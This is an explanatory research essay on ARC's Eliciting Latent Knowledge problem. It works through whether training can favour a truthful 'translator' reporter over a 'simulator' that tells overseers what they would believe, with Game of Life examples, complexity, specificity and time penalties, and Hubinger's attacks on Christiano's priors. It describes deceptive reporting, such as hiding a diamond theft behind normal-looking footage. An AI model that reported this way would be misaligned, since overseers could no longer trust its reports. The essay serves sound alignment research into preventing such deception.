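Christiano and colleagues were quite skeptical that sharing would favor the translator over the simulator. The predictor has to describe people anyway, and the translator's rules connecting words to the world could do some of that describing, which would offset part of their length. But the simulator can also share with the predictor. Suppose the predictor uses 5 million bits to describe the overseer, a self-built simulator takes 5.15 million, and the translator takes 8 million. Without sharing, the translator is 2.85 million bits longer. If anything the reporter and predictor have in common is counted only once, the simulator saves the full 5 million, since its model of the overseer is the same as the predictor's. The translator cannot save more than that on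 the overseer, so it is still at least 2.85 million bits longer. ARC describes this as "treading water". To get ahead, the translator's rules would have to shorten the predictor's description of something besides people, and ARC did not consider the question completely settled.

Sharing also affects how much data training needs. A reporter that can learn from 10,000 examples tolerates any error rate well below one in 10,000, so it helps if the reporter learns quickly. The easy way to achieve this is to start the reporter from the predictor's parameters, but Christiano and colleagues warn that this could speed up learning the wrong policy, because the reporter would also inherit the machinery for predicting people. They suspected that a truthful reporter might need a lot of data, because in the hardest cases it is complicated compared with the predictor.

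## The case that the answer reverses as models grow

Both cases so far compare the two reporters for a predictor of a given size. Christiano and colleagues let the size vary in their main argument against relying on simplicity. They accept that the translator may be shorter than the simulator while the predictor is fairly small, but argue that it eventually becomes longer as the predictor grows. People who expect truthful reporters and people who expect simulators could then both be right about models of different sizes.

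### A fixed cost and a rising one

A simulator's length depends on how complicated the overseer is, so it stays about the same as the predictor grows. The translator's functions start from the predictor's variables. A bigger predictor can have more variables, and they can be further from human concepts. ARC saw no obvious upper limit on how complicated the functions could become.

Suppose a reporter has to count the people in a room. If the predictor represents the world as rigid bodies, the reporter has to identify which bodies are people. If the predictor represents molecules, the reporter must first work out which molecules make up each body. If the predictor represents atoms, the reporter must also find the molecules, and if it represents fields, the reporter must also find the atoms. Each layer lengthens the chain of functions the reporter needs, while the simulator still interprets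 the same video.

Asking only one narrow question delays the reversal but does not prevent it. A translator for one question can use much longer functions before it becomes longer than the simulator, but it eventually will if the length of those functions has no upper limit.

The layers of physics are mostly a convenient illustration, and ARC doubts that real models will differ from people in quite that way. A predictor might instead work at a higher level than people do, forecasting events from principles about how ideas spread without representing what any individual believes. ARC worried most about messy mismatches, in which the predictor's variables are neither higher- nor lower-level versions of human concepts and may not look like concepts at all. In 2021, ARC already thought that translation was plausibly quite complex for existing networks. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*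 considers an extreme case, in which a faithful translation is too long to fit inside the system, so no amount of training could produce a translator.

How strange a model's concepts are to us seems to matter more than its size, and a larger model need not have stranger concepts. A diamond is carbon atoms in a repeating lattice, so a model that predicts the world atom by atom would need only a short function to find one, and the same function would reject a glass fake. Nobody could write an equally short atomic rule for a person. The SmartVault's question about a diamond might therefore be much easier to translate into atomic terms than ARC's question about people in a room.

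Several later counterexamples from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) depend on the reversal. One prize proposal rewarded reporters whose answers varied with the predictor's internal state. ARC replied that a bad reporter could use that state as a random seed for choosing among the worlds that fit the footage. This takes less computation than translating if the simulator is already much simpler and faster than the translator, as the scaling argument is supposed to show.

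### Objects made of cells

To check that the argument still works when stated precisely, Christiano and colleagues set it in the Game of Life, a simulated world invented by the mathematician John Conway. The world is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbors, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and all other cells die or stay dead.

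The predictor has learned these rules. It starts with a probability for each possible history of the grid, discards the histories that contradict the observations, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. People in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and they explain changes in these totals with a short list of objects. One object, D, has five cells and moves diagonally. People believe active regions emit a D on 2 percent of steps, and they label anything they can't identify as "active" or "stable".

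Suppose someone asks how likely a D is to be at a certain place and time. The translator looks up the pattern of cells that makes a D, then adds up the probabilities of all the histories that contain the pattern there. The simulator converts each history into block totals, works out what a person would infer from those totals, and averages the results, giving more weight to likelier histories.

The simulator and the translator disagree when something produces misleading totals. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier write-up of a week's work with Christiano, describes such a case at roughly the scale of a real camera. Each block has 10<sup>14</sup> cells, and people see only how many are alive, a number of about 47 bits. They use these totals to distinguish still life, which does not change, from soup, which churns unpredictably. They have built thick walls of still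 life to protect something. An adversary gets through by turning a section of wall into soup that regulates its own cell count, so that the totals look like those of still life. The simulator answers that the wall is intact, while the translator answers that part of it is soup.

The same write-up points out that correct translations can sound absurd. People in this world don't know about glider guns, patterns that emit gliders (the D objects) indefinitely. They think gliders occasionally emerge from soup by chance. If a translator correctly forecasts a billion gliders from one patch of soup, the overseer's model will give that forecast almost no probability.

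ARC's comparison depends on two components, because it assumes that the rest adds little. The translator needs a dictionary from objects to cell patterns, and the simulator needs an account of how objects behave. As the objects people care about come to consist of more cells, the dictionary grows in proportion, because it has to specify every cell. The account of behavior grows more slowly, since people can describe how an object moves without knowing what each cell is doing. Running time also grows faster for the translator, which has to check every cell, while the simulator compares objects with observations, which ARC assumes become coarser as the objects get larger.

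All the figures in the table below are invented. For an object with *n* cells, the translator needs one bit per cell and the simulator needs 2,000 + 20√*n* bits. One might expect the square root if people kept track of an object's outline and ignored its interior.

| Cells per object (*n*) | Translator (bits) | Simulator (bits) | Shorter reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 2,100 | Translator |
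| 400 | 400 | 2,400 | Translator |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 3,000 | Translator |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | Simulator |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 22,000 | Simulator |

The translator and the simulator are equally long near *n* = 3,100. At a million cells, the translator is about 45 times as long. With a more complicated overseer, the lengths become equal at a larger *n*. If the fixed part of the simulator were 200,000 bits instead of 2,000, they would be equal near *n* = 209,000.

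ARC concludes only that a reversal is possible, which is all the example supports. The example assumes that the account of behavior grows slowly, without deriving this from the rules of the game. The dictionary grows in proportion to the number of cells only if the patterns are irregular. A row of 1,000 copies of one 100-cell part has 100,000 cells, but describing it takes little more than 100 bits. This objection is weaker against the argument about running time, because the translator may have to check every copy even if it can describe them all briefly.

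Another way to shorten the dictionary is to replace it with a search. A program could define D as the smallest pattern that moves the way people say a D moves, then try patterns until it found one. In *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, the alignment researcher Leo Gao makes the related point that if a way to find the translator exists at all, its description need be little longer than a statement of the problem, but the procedure it describes could take a tremendous amount of computation and be very large as a neural network. In the Game of Life, a D fits in a 3-by-3 square, which has 512 possible patterns, but a 56-by-56 square, about the size at which the figures in the table cross, has 2<sup>3,136</sup>. So the translator's shortest description might never become longer than the simulator's, even if training could not find any network that contains the translator.

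### An overseer that grows too

The reversal depends on the simulator's length growing more slowly than the translator's as models get larger. If the simulator in the table took 2,000 + 2*n* bits, the translator would be shorter at every model size.

A commenter on the ARC report argued that something like this might happen because the overseer may have help. In the more ambitious strategies ARC considers, AI assistants teach the overseer as much as the compute budget allows. Developers with enough compute for a bigger predictor can also give the overseer more assistance, and the simulator then has to reproduce the judgments of a better-informed overseer.

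ARC accepted the point in its reply but expected it to matter more for running time than for description length. Developers can use an enormous amount of computation to label one example, since they don't need many to rule out bad reporters. It is less clear that they can keep making the overseer's model longer, because there may be a limit to the best account of the world that people can reach by doing science. The assistants would also probably share their parameters with the predictor, in which case they might add little to what it already contains. ARC presented these as differences of degree and expressed no strong view.

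Even an assisted overseer may fall behind. Christiano and colleagues note that gradient descent and human inquiry are different processes, and either could be the more efficient way to acquire a given piece of knowledge. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The model that explains could well cost much more to train. If so, a developer with a fixed budget could build a predictor but not assistants able to pass on what it knows.

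### A translator no bigger than the predictor

Christiano accepts that the translator could become arbitrarily complex, but doubts that it could become arbitrarily complex *relative to the predictor*. The translator might, for example, always need 0.1 percent as much computation as the predictor, in which case its computation would grow without limit as the predictor's did but remain a small addition. He hopes the translator's complexity can be bounded by the complexity of whatever the predictor uses to lower its loss, plus a term that depends only on the overseer's model.

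This is good news for anyone worried that honest AI will be too expensive to build, but it does not prevent the reversal. Suppose the simulator takes a billion operations to answer a question, whatever the predictor's size, and the translator takes 0.1 percent as many operations as the predictor. The translator then takes fewer operations than the simulator until the predictor uses a trillion, and more from then on. Developers could still easily afford the translator beyond that point, but a training process that favored the reporter with fewer operations would pick the simulator.

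The bound also looks more plausible for computation than for description length because, as ARC acknowledges, a predictor may be much simpler to describe than its translator. For example, the rules of the Game of Life fit in one sentence, but a dictionary of its large, irregular patterns could fill a book.

Christiano and colleagues concede that they cannot keep adding layers forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. This puts a separate limit on the resources the translator needs in their example, but that limit could be far above the point where the answer reverses.

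Gao argues that with unlimited computation, the best way to predict a room would be something like simulating all its air molecules, so human concepts must eventually stop being the best ones for prediction. That limit is very distant, since an ordinary room contains about 10<sup>27</sup> air molecules, and a computer that performed 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second would need some 30 years to perform one operation on each. Any predictor that people can build will have to summarize. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that its summaries will resemble human concepts, but they may not.

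A sizable part of Gao's remaining optimism depends on human concepts being easy to map from the predictor's. But Gao expects the predictor's concepts to diverge from human ones as models become more capable, especially beyond human level. Gao also warns against extrapolating from experiments, because even if concepts became more human-like as models grew, the trend could reverse before the models were powerful enough to be dangerous. The convergence studies described earlier cannot rule out such a reversal, since they cover only the models tested.

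Understanding what people are asking doesn't help the model much either. Gao imagines a person in a room with a computer that predicts camera footage by simulating molecules. The person knows what "is the diamond really there?" means, but still has to make sense of the simulation to find out. A network that never needed to do this in training would probably not have learned how. The same difficulty could affect models that write out their reasoning in words. If a model's internal steps are very unlike human ones, turning them into text may take more work than producing the justification a person would have written.

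### How much the predictor can be said to know

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, thought the whole project might fail if the translator could be arbitrarily complex. A training process can only search among reporters up to some limit of complexity, so if the translator can always exceed that limit, no process is sure to find it. Demski therefore looked for a definition of knowledge under which reporting what the predictor knows requires only bounded complexity, and described three levels.

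The most demanding level counts everything that anyone could infer from the predictor's activity. If the predictor represents how someone has set up a line of dominoes, the reporter has to be able to report how they will fall. A reporter that met this standard would leave nothing out, but the inferences could take unlimited computation.

At the middle level, a system knows something if a computationally similar version of the system could report it. Demski gives the example of owning a book that describes an extremely fast sorting algorithm. The owner knows, in a practical sense, how to sort quickly, because they can look the algorithm up and use it, but they wouldn't know this if their copy were encrypted.

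L-knowledge is Demski's attempt to make this exact. Consider a program that reads a record of everything the predictor computed in some situation and outputs two bits. One bit indicates whether the program can settle a given yes-or-no question in that situation. If it can, the other bit is the answer. Let *K* be the program's length and *T* its running time. The predictor has L-knowledge of the answer if there is a program that can settle the question in that situation, with

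*K* + log *T* < *L*.

The program has to be right in every situation where it gives an answer. Otherwise, the answer to every question would count as known, because one program could always answer yes and another could always answer no. With base-2 logarithms, a 1,000-bit program that runs for about a million steps scores 1,020, so the answer is known for any *L* above that.

Demski pointed out that a program that is right 95 percent of the time does not count as knowledge at all, and that a program can wrongly count by recognizing one particular situation and printing a stored answer. The second flaw worried Demski less, because for safety it is better to count too much as knowledge than too little.

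The logarithm causes a further problem because it lets even very long running times add little to the score. Trying every possible 128-bit key takes about 2<sup>128</sup> times as long as trying one, but adds only 128 to the score. If *L* is high enough to allow a translator of 10,000 bits, the figure Christiano used for illustration, the contents of the encrypted book count as known after all. Other formulas would give time more weight. But any formula has to weight time against length, and if one reporter is shorter and the other faster, that weighting determines which scores lower.

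The least demanding level requires the system to know what it knows. Demski imagines someone who believes that water is made of tiny demons but whose predictions all agree with ordinary chemistry. A slightly different version of that person could give the right answers, but the person doesn't know this. Demski suggests that deception requires being aware that one could tell the truth. A reporter that covered only this level might be enough to rule out deception, and training might find it more easily. Demski had no formal definition for this level.

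Demski conjectured that whenever a system's plans rely on a fact, the system has L-knowledge of that fact for some fairly low *L*. Suppose the vault's AI launches the whole building into space, diamond included, while every sensor reading looks normal. Its plan relies on facts that the owner does not have. If the conjecture is true, the facts behind a harmful plan like this would stay easy to report even in a very large model. The conjecture would offer less protection when the AI merely ignores something, such as a burglar who fools the sensors without affecting the AI's reward.

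### Bounding one question at a time

A later post built on L-knowledge to show that any single answerable question can be answered in steps whose total length and running time are bounded. A person can split a hard question into simpler ones, and split those in turn, until every remaining question needs only a fact that the person already has. The combined length and running time of all the steps are an upper limit on what the answer requires. A reporter that starts with the same facts could follow the same steps, so the same limit applies to it.

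There is no such ceiling for all questions together, because someone can always ask a harder one. The post's goal is therefore a reporter that honestly answers a finite list of questions, rather than every question. For the SmartVault, the list might contain whether the diamond is in the vault and a few follow-up questions for unusual cases.

The same post disputes Christiano's bound. A predictor might represent the diamond's position and the vault's boundaries without ever computing whether one is inside the other. That comparison is easy, but answering other questions could require any amount of computation beyond what the predictor does. Christiano could reply that the predictor knows only what it uses to lower its loss. The post objects that this definition of knowledge is too narrow. Once a screen covers the camera, events behind it no longer affect the footage, so by that definition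 the predictor would not know about the theft.

The post's ceiling covers the work of reasoning from the facts a person starts with, but leaves out the work of translating those facts from the predictor's representation. One such fact might be "that object is a diamond". If a predictor represents only atoms, its reporter must work this fact out before taking the first step of reasoning. This translation is the most important part for the scaling argument, because ARC expected the work it requires to grow.

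Gao reached a more pessimistic conclusion about training methods in *Alignment Stream of Thought*, a sequence of rough, work-in-progress posts. In the worst case, a method can find the translator only if it takes the particular predictor into account. Two predictors might forecast identical footage even though only one represents that a thief has taken the diamond and put up a screen. People would give both the same labels, so a method can't use the labels to match each predictor with the right reporter. A fixed preference for reporters with a certain structure wouldn't solve this either. This would rule out most of the proposals in ARC's report and among its prize entries.

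One version of the argument relies on counting. A single simulator works with every predictor that stores its footage in the same format. If the simulator takes *N* bits, fewer than 2<sup>*N*</sup> programs are shorter. So if at least 2<sup>*N*</sup> possible predictors each need a different translator, at least one translator is no shorter than the simulator, and a preference for short reporters cannot favor that translator. This argument does not depend on the claim, made in another version, that a translator for one predictor would act as a simulator when attached to another. A commenter objected that the translator would more likely produce nonsense, which seems right.

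Such predictors may be rare among those that training produces. There are also too few short descriptions for all of them to be simple, since any set of 2<sup>*N*</sup> different predictors must include some that take at least *N* bits to describe. The counting argument therefore works only for predictors at least about as complex as the simulator. That complexity is 5.15 million bits, using the earlier invented figure for a simulator that builds its own model of the overseer.

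## Whether penalizing complexity can favor truthful reporting

Developers who believe that the translator is shorter than the simulator can penalize complexity to favor the translator. They can add the sum of the squared parameters to the loss, or use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. They can also stop training early, before the network has moved far from its starting point, or give the reporter fewer parameters. Christiano and colleagues did not choose among these methods because they expected one counterexample to defeat them all: if the translator grows with the predictor and the simulator does not, any such penalty eventually favors the simulator.

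The more ambitious proposals change how the bits are counted by giving the translator credit for information that training has to specify anyway, either about the people inside the predictor or about the predictor as a whole.

### Letting the translator pay for itself

In the pointer argument, a complexity penalty disfavors the translator because the model specifies language twice, once in the translator's rules and once in the predictor's model of people. Also in 2021, Christiano proposed avoiding this duplication by specifying language in the translator and then inferring much of the model of people from it.

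The model in this proposal has one predictor and two heads, which are output parts that each answer the question. One head is the translator and the other is the simulator. Christiano described a prior that generates such models in two stages:

1. Draw the first part of the parameters at random from a simplicity prior. This part contains both heads and about half of the predictor, but none of the facts about how people answer questions.
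2. Draw the rest at random, including those facts. If the heads disagree anywhere on the training set, discard this second part and draw again until they agree.

Training then means finding the parameters most likely to have produced the training data. Write θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub> for the two parts and *A* for agreement between the heads. A complete model whose heads agree has the prior probability

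P(θ<sub>1</sub>) × P(θ<sub>2</sub> | θ<sub>1</sub>) / P(*A* | θ<sub>1</sub>).

The denominator is the chance that a randomly drawn second part makes the heads agree. If that chance is small, dividing by it gives the model a large bonus.

In an example with invented numbers, a permissive first part has probability 1/2 and accepts every second part. A demanding first part has probability 1/16 and accepts only the right second part, which has a 1/8 chance of being drawn. Without redrawing, the permissive first part and the right second part have a joint probability of 1/16, while the demanding first part and the same second part have a joint probability of 1/128. With redrawing, the demanding first part always ends up with the right second part, so both pairs have probability 1/16.

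Christiano's sum works the same way. He used his earlier figures of 1,000 bits for the simulator's rule and 10,000 for the translator's, with *N* bits for the predictor. The first stage costs *N*/2 + 11,000 bits. The second would cost *N*/2, but agreement gives some of that back. How much depends on how rarely a random model of people would use language correctly. Random translation rules have a 2<sup>−10,000</sup> chance of being the right ones. If random models of people do no better, agreement saves 10,000 bits, and the total is

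(*N*/2 + 11,000) + (*N*/2 − 10,000) = *N* + 1,000.

The simulator alone takes exactly as many bits, so the translator has made up its whole disadvantage of 9,000 bits. Christiano did not expect it to gain any more. However strict a condition the translator sets, the second stage can meet it by building a copy of the translator into the predictor in place of a realistic model of people. Agreement can therefore save at most as many bits as the translator takes.

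Saving all of these bits requires a training set with correct labels and a great many questions. If random models of people answered yes-or-no questions like coin flips, 100 questions would rule out all but one model in 2<sup>100</sup> and save only 100 bits. Saving 10,000 bits would take 10,000 such questions. The calculation also fails if random models of people are better at language than random rules are. Christiano gave the extreme example of a predictor that simulates physics from the big bang until creatures with language evolve. Agreement would then be less surprising and would save fewer bits, though he thought another technique could deal with such cases.

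An ordinary simplicity prior could in principle find the same saving, because a short program could include an instruction to fill in the people so that the heads agree. But the program would have to repeat that search every time it answered a question. The two-stage prior moves the search into training. This still takes a lot of computation, because working out the chance of agreement for each candidate first part is itself an optimization problem. Christiano hoped to avoid solving that problem from scratch at every step by making small alternating updates to the two parts, much as developers train generative adversarial networks, in which two networks compete.

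A commenter on *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* asked what the second head was for, since a prior that requires both heads to give identical outputs seems no different from one that generates a single head and copies it. Hubinger replied that the order of the steps matters, because the complexity penalty counts the bits needed to state a condition but not those needed to satisfy it. Two copies of the simulator agree whatever the rest of the model contains, so their agreement saves no bits and they take *N* + 1,000 bits to specify. A translator and a simulator agree only if the predictor contains a good enough model of people. Even then, they need to agree only on questions that people understand, so they can still give different answers about a hidden theft.

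### Breaking the tie with better labels

Christiano's second step was meant to give the translator an actual advantage, and it uses two labeling processes. In the simple one, a person just answers the question. The careful one is the AI-assisted process from the pointer argument, and a pointer to it takes 2,000 bits instead of 1,000.

Developers would build a small dataset of questions that the simple process gets right. They would then build a larger one by adding cases in which the simple process makes a mistake and the careful process catches it. The added cases might make the dataset a tenth larger, and some could be hypothetical situations generated by a model. The heads have to agree on the small dataset, but only the first head, which supplies the model's answers, has to fit the large one.

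Either head might turn out to be the translator, a simulator of the simple process or a simulator of the careful process. That makes nine combinations:

| First head (gives the answers) | Second head | Bits beyond *N* |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | Simple simulator | 11,000 − 10,000 = 1,000 |
| Translator | Careful simulator | 12,000 − 10,000 = 2,000 |
| Translator | Translator | 10,000 |
| Careful simulator | Translator | 12,000 − 10,000 = 2,000 |
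| Careful simulator | Careful simulator | 2,000 |
| Careful simulator | Simple simulator | At least 2,000, less whatever agreement saves |
| Simple simulator | Any of the three | Ruled out by the large dataset |

In the simplest combination that fits the data, the translator gives the answers. Its advantage is 1,000 bits, the difference in complexity between simulating the careful process and simulating the simple one. If the careful process were no harder to simulate, the advantage would disappear. Christiano expected it to be harder mainly because the AI assistants could be as large as the model in training, and a model cannot easily contain a copy of something its own size. His biggest concern was that simulating even the simple process efficiently might require tricks of similar complexity.

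The proposal also works only if the savings fall within narrow limits. If agreement saved only 8,500 of the translator's 10,000 bits, the best combination with a truthful first head would need *N* + 2,500 bits, and two careful simulators would be simpler at *N* + 2,000. The small dataset must therefore determine at least nine-tenths of correct language use. Agreement between the careful and simple simulators must also save less than 1,000 bits, or that pair would be at least as simple as the truthful combination. Christiano thought this plausible because the careful process usually gives the same answer as the simple one, but he admitted that the assumption might fail. He called the assumptions together somewhat heroic.

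Another commenter on Hubinger's post doubted that the small dataset could be rich enough, because people are confident about closed questions, such as how many chairs are in a room, but less so about open ones, such as how to design a chair. A model trained on closed questions might learn to put a given fact into words without learning which of many true things to say. Christiano answered that closed questions might be enough, because people could settle open ones through a debate that draws on the model's answers to closed ones. The SmartVault's owner only needs the answer to a closed question.

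### Hubinger's attacks

Hubinger examined the first step, which aims only for a tie, in a game similar to builder-breaker. An attack succeeds if it produces a model that has a lower complexity penalty and does something other than the intended translation.

Most of the attacks are easier to follow if the second head outputs only "pass" or "fail". The prior then redraws the second part of the model until the result is a pass. The intended model tests whether the translator and the simulator agree. But a first part can impose any other test by using the bits needed to state it, so a simulator can use tests to recover bits too.

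The bit-splitting problem is about where to divide the model. The intended model needs its second part to contain the facts about people and little else. A penalty on squared parameters may work against that division because it favors spreading computation evenly over all available parameters. One parameter of size 2 adds a penalty of 4, while two of size 1 add a total of 2. Hubinger had no satisfactory solution, but pointed out that this pressure depends on the kind of penalty. If the penalty were the absolute size of each parameter, both arrangements would add 2. Nobody knows which kind of penalty better describes the bias of real networks. Hubinger suggested networks whose parts can grow during training, with a penalty proportional to their size.

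In the composition attack, the simulator puts the entire predictor in the second part and requires it to be logically consistent. This test is short, and random predictors rarely pass it, so the simulator saves bits. The translator can also require both consistency and agreement, but the savings may overlap. Suppose consistency alone saves 3,000 bits, agreement alone saves 10,000, and the two together save 12,000. Ignoring the bits needed to state the tests, the simulator takes *N* − 2,000 bits and the translator takes *N* − 1,000. The simulator is therefore shorter by 1,000 bits, which is the size of the overlap. Hubinger sketched a prior with many rounds of redrawing, in which a model would impose consistency first and specify the translator afterwards. The translator's rules could then benefit from the consistency requirement. Hubinger had not fully worked this out and was unsure that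 it would be enough.

Hubinger considered dataset conditioning probably the most damaging attack on the original proposal. The prior applies the test to the training data, so a simulator can require the predictor to work out one part of each training input from another, such as the end of a video from its beginning. This test takes few bits to state, but passing it requires most of a good model of the world, probably including human language. The translator can impose the same test, but the predictor then already has to model correctly how people talk, so agreement between the heads is no longer surprising and offsets almost none of the translator's complexity.

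A promising patch for this attack was to apply the test to every possible input instead of only the training data. To exploit real data, a simulator would then need its own rule for recognizing it, and that rule might be nearly as long as the predictor. Hubinger found a possible shortcut. If the training data contains cryptographically signed documents, a short rule can recognize them by their signature. In practice, a second network would have to search for inputs that fail the test. If that network never saw the training data, it could not produce signed documents and the shortcut would not help the simulator, but it might be impossible to train a useful network under that restriction.

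Checking every input also includes questions that people cannot answer, on which the translator and the simulator are supposed to disagree. The test therefore has to be limited to questions that the person should understand. If these are defined as the questions on which the person's answer matches the translator's, the test passes automatically. Any other definition takes extra bits, and Hubinger had no short definition, though it seemed likely that one exists.

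The attack with event-avoiding humans keeps the translator but corrupts the predictor's model of people. Hubinger's example is what a person would say after living for a million years, which takes many bits to predict and never comes up in training. A predictor can save those bits by representing people as never choosing to live that long. The heads' answers then no longer have to match on such difficult questions, and the false model still fits the data.

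To fix this kind of problem, Christiano had suggested that training treat the translator's answers as fixed while pushing the heads to agree, which would remove the benefit of making the world simpler than it is. He was unsure whether the idea could be expressed as a prior over programs. Hubinger found a way to do this that gave the intended model a factor-of-two advantage against the attack, and he suspected that repeating the procedure could make the factor as large as necessary. However, one step requires sampling uniformly from all possible models, which is probably impossible with a neural network. Hubinger hoped that Christiano's original fix would have the same effect in practice.

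The attack called "rocks for brains" exploits the rule about which questions people should understand, which relies on the predictor's model of people. If the second part of the model describes someone who understands nothing, no question qualifies, so the heads never have to agree and the model passes the test. Such a person might take only 50 bits to describe. At least one random draw in 2<sup>50</sup> would then pass, so the test could save no more than 50 bits. The translator would need *N* + 10,950 bits, compared with *N* + 1,000 for the simulator. The attack works even if the description of a mindless person doesn't fit the training data, because the saving depends on how rarely random draws pass the test.

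Hubinger judged this basically fatal to the version that checks every input. The version that checks only the training data fails because of dataset conditioning instead, so the post calls the choice between them "pick your poison". The most direct repair would be a short rule that picks out basic facts about the world without consulting any model of people. Hubinger did not think this would be especially difficult, but the post does not construct one. It also leaves for later how to turn any of these priors into a loss function.

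### Penalizing reporters that fit many predictors

In ARC's report, Christiano and colleagues consider another way to favor the translator, which they compare to a dictionary. The translator might check for a diamond in the room by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. This test works only if those variables have the meanings the translator assigns them. In most other predictors they would mean something else, and the translator's answers would be gibberish. But the simulator works with any predictor that stores footage in the same way.

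The specificity penalty therefore grows with the number of predictors a reporter could work with. In its simplest form, it adds the logarithm of that number to the reporter's length. The logarithm is the number of bits needed to identify the real predictor, given the reporter. If only eight predictors give sensible answers when attached to a certain reporter, for example, three more bits are enough to say which is the real one. The translator's parameters answer questions and also help to describe the predictor, so the predictor and translator together might take fewer bits than the predictor and simulator, even if the translator is longer than the simulator.

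Counting predictors directly is impractical, so ARC's algorithm searches for the simplest predictor that works with the reporter. Writing |*R*| for the length of the reporter, |*P*| for the length of the real predictor and |*P*′| for the length of that simplest alternative, the penalty is

|*R*| + |*P*| − |*P*′|.

The difference |*P*| − |*P*′| is the part of the predictor that the reporter does not help to explain. To count as "working", a reporter must do more than give answers that are plausible individually. Otherwise the simplest alternative would be a predictor that is certain nothing interesting ever happens, and the translator and the simulator would work equally well with it. ARC would also check conditional probabilities, such as how likely a diamond is to stay in place from one minute to the next. A reporter might also lower its penalty by making the search for alternatives too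 hard. A real algorithm would have to guard against that, perhaps by measuring how much the reporter helps to explain each training step.

The next table reuses the invented lengths of 8 million bits for a translator and 5.15 million bits for a simulator with its own model of the overseer. The predictor has 100 million bits.

| Reporter | Reporter's length (million bits) | Simplest predictor that works (million bits) | Penalty (million bits) |
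|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 8 | 60 | 48 |
| Simulator | 5.15 | 10 | 95.15 |
| Simulator that memorizes the predictor | 105.15 | 100 | 105.15 |

The last row is ARC's counterexample, a simulator that stores a copy of one particular predictor. If the actual predictor matches the copy, the simulator answers as the overseer would, and otherwise it outputs nonsense. It therefore works with exactly one predictor, which is the best possible score for specificity. It also need not take much longer to run, because it can check one random detail of the predictor before each answer, and any difference will show up over many questions.

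With a large, complicated predictor, memorizing adds more bits than it saves. It could improve the simulator's score if developers gave specificity more weight than length. If specificity had triple weight, for instance, the translator in the table would score 128 million and the memorizing simulator would still score 105.15 million. ARC specifies that specificity and length must count equally.

Even with equal weights, the counterexample limits what the penalty can achieve. A simulator's score need not exceed its own length plus the predictor's, while a translator's score is at least its own length. If the predictor took only 2 million bits, the memorizing simulator would score 7.15 million and the translator at least 8 million, with lower scores being better. The simulator always scores better when the predictor is shorter than the difference in length between the two reporters, here 2.85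 million bits. A predictor this short could still have an enormous number of variables, as in the Game of Life.

A realistic predictor is long because it has to describe people, but a simulator already contains a model of the overseer and does not need to memorize that part again. If the predictor took 6 million bits, 5 million of them describing the overseer, the simulator would have to memorize only the other 1 million. This would bring the simulator to 6.15 million bits, still less than the translator's 8 million.

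ARC's algorithm also has a simpler loophole, which works even when the predictor is complicated. A simulator can store only the predictor's length and output nonsense whenever it is attached to a shorter predictor. If the predictor is 100 million bits long, storing its length takes 27 bits. The simplest predictor that works with this simulator then has 100 million bits, and the penalty falls to about 5.15 million, far below the translator's 48 million. The loophole exists because the algorithm uses the length of the simplest working predictor in place of a count of all the predictors that work. This simulator still works with a great many predictors of 100 million bits, so a penalty based on the actual count would not favor it, but that penalty would be much harder to compute.

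ARC saw significant promise in the specificity penalty when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, which appeared to be the typical case. This assessment seems right for the original idea of counting predictors, but not for the algorithm as written.

### Compressing the translator through consistency

A short predictor leaves little for the translator to explain, but it may offer another way to save bits. If the predictor and the overseer's concepts are both simple, a search could probably reconstruct much of a long list of rules connecting them. Christiano and colleagues propose specifying only part of the reporter and filling in the rest with whatever makes its answers consistent with what the overseer already knows. Their unrealistic example is a predictor that represents the world as quarks. The reporter would contain a family of possible definitions of a diamond in terms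 of quarks, along with the facts that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and come from the earth's mantle. Training would then search the family for a definition that fits those facts.

Defining diamonds by a few facts could take fewer bits than simulating the overseer, which requires everything the overseer believes about diamonds. A few facts may be enough because even one short fact can rule out a great many candidate definitions. For example, it takes only a few words to say that a diamond stays hard for years, but almost no randomly chosen definition in terms of quarks would pick out something that does. The overseer's other beliefs about diamonds would then follow as predictions, and if those came true, that would be evidence that the search had found the right definition.

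The proposal generalizes Christiano's two-stage prior. In the earlier proposal, agreement between the heads helped to fill in the predictor's model of people, whereas here consistency fills in the translator. The search again takes place during training, so the reporter does not have to repeat it for every question. ARC hoped to combine this approach with the specificity penalty. The penalty helps most when the predictor is complicated, while consistency should help most when the predictor is simple.

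ARC did not settle what should count as consistent. One option is to require the reporter's answers to match the overseer's conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a block will be in the same place a moment later. Some of these will be wrong, so the requirement must tolerate mistakes without becoming so loose that any answers pass. ARC postponed this problem because it saw a bigger one.

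The family of definitions has to exclude the simulator, or the search may find it. "Whatever arrangement of quarks would convince someone watching the footage that a diamond is present" is also a definition in terms of quarks. It would fit the known facts about diamonds very well, since people learned those facts from what they could observe. Allowing only definitions that refer to quarks in one small region might exclude it, but would also exclude concepts that depend on distant events, such as who owns the diamond. Researchers could use machine learning to search for a suitable family rather than design one by hand, but ARC was not sure that one exists.

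## Whether penalizing computation can favor truthful reporting

Christiano and colleagues also considered penalizing the time a reporter takes to answer. They found a counterexample to this too, but thought it left much more hope than the earlier ones.

### Reusing the predictor's inference

Developers could cap a reporter's computation instead of adding a speed penalty to the loss. Either approach works only if the reporter can control how much computation it uses, but a single pass through an ordinary network uses the same amount for every question. In *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022), Paul Colognese describes two designs that would give a network this control. With early exiting, developers attach output layers partway through the network so that it can answer before the last layer. With pondering, a small network takes its own output as input and runs again for as many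 rounds as it needs.

A time penalty seems to have the same weakness as a complexity penalty. If the translator has to read most of a predictor's 10 trillion variables to answer a question, it will be slower than a simulator that always takes a billion operations.

But how long the simulator runs depends on how well it does inference. Running a Bayes net forwards is easy. You choose values for the first variables, then for the ones that depend on them, and so on. Working backwards from footage to its causes can be far harder. With 40 hidden yes-or-no causes, about 1.1 trillion combinations might explain what the camera shows, and each additional cause doubles that number. A simulator has to stop searching at some point, and if it stops too early, it will get some answers wrong.

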